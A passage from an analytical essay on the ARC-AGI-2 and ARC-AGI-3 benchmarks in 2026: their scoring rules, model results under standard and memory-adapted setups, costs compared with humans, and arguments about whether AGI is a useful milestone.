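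Small systems have also made progress on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters (fewer than the smallest GPT-3), scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than the 24% that won the previous year's contest, although the winning score came from a different, private set of puzzles. Four teams passed 85% on the private set in 2026.

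The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them harder than the public ones, with different rules. They also checked whether one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, which meant the games were probably too similar.

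A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops a few very fast levels from making up for unfinished ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

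In March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. Faisal reports that the highest score on the standard setup was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Not reported |
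| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The setups differ in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

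OpenAI had argued for such features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. Turning on two memory settings tripled its score.

The adapted setup seems closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their earlier moves. It also isn't designed specifically for these games. But the standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone. Both are reasonable tests, so a milestone has to specify one in advance. Otherwise, the question "Will an AI match people on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" could have two answers.

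People can also raise a model's score by writing software specifically for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a program from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a purpose-built agent that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for the games. It runs on an openly available general LLM, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The result shows that a high score can owe a lot to human engineering aimed at the test, but it doesn't show that a narrow system can win these games, because the agent uses a general model.

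### What the rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize concluded that it had surpassed human parity on this measure. Because the games were private and unlike the public ones, this is good evidence against the view that LLMs can handle only cases close to their training data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't easily tell how many similar games a developer has used in training.

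OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize did not agree that the model was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called success on the test impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. Trials by Epoch AI have since supported this view, as neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.2 Astra produced work that met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

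Cost is another reason for caution. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human participants cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the model was roughly 20 times as expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows up to five times the cost of human labour.

The speed of the rise also shows how easily people can misread failure. No model scored even 1% on these games in May, but four months later one had essentially mastered them. A forecaster in May could have taken the low scores as evidence that general capability was some way off, since a general system would surely manage the games.

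ARC-AGI's designers aim to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and to make a new test when models close the gap on the old one. They don't treat any one version as the final milestone. Faisal reports that they plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### What a better test would cost

In a test that met all the criteria, the organisers might set projects in ten occupations, including translation, with each project taking a professional about a week. They would write the projects after the developer had finished the AI system, and the same system would have to do all of them. Experts would then compare its work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

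If the experts preferred the machine's work in 25 of 50 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. With 200 of 400, the range would narrow to between 45% and 55%. But 400 week-long projects add up to nearly eight years of professional work. At $2,000 a week, they would cost $800,000, not including the experts' fees, and the organisers would need new projects to test the next system.

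This partly explains why so many proposed milestones rely on short questions with definite answers. The expense is not prohibitive, though. The ARC Prize Foundation offered $2 million in prizes in 2026.

### Whether AGI should be a milestone at all

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) argue that even a better test would not make AGI a useful milestone. The explosion of an atomic bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had happened and its effects were immediate. Kapoor and Narayanan think neither is true of AGI.

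They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Some depend on effects, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, which requires systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so this definition measures social conditions as well as the system's abilities. Others depend on what happens inside a system, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which is very hard to observe. The most common kind depends on test results, which encourages developers to build systems that score well on the tests without being useful elsewhere.

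Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. People would still have to develop products, retrain staff and change laws, which took decades with electricity and computers.

They are probably right that there will be no single, obvious moment when AGI arrives. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra fits their account, because OpenAI and the makers of the test drew different conclusions from the same score. Their claim that nothing would follow from AGI is less secure, because they assume AI will spread about as slowly as earlier technologies. They allow for one possible exception, AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and say that early warning of this is important. Since they add that definitions of AGI don't capture this exception, their argument supports choosing a different milestone rather than having none.

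People who write contracts, policies and forecasts need thresholds that others can observe. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI unless the forecaster specifies what would count as AGI. A safety rule for "highly capable" systems leaves developers to decide whether it applies to them.

According to natlikethat's blog post *Why there is no AGI*, Microsoft and OpenAI's original contract let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. A date is easy to observe and suits a contract that mainly needs certainty, but it doesn't work as a trigger for a policy meant to respond to what AI can do.

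Most such policies need a threshold for the ability that matters to the decision, not a definition of AGI. A government worried about AI speeding up AI development can track time horizons in programming, and a translation agency planning its hiring can track Time to Edit. Broader questions, such as when AI could do most office jobs, do need a general threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is a good starting point because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets limits on both quality and cost. However, checking whether a system meets it would require trials in many kinds of work.
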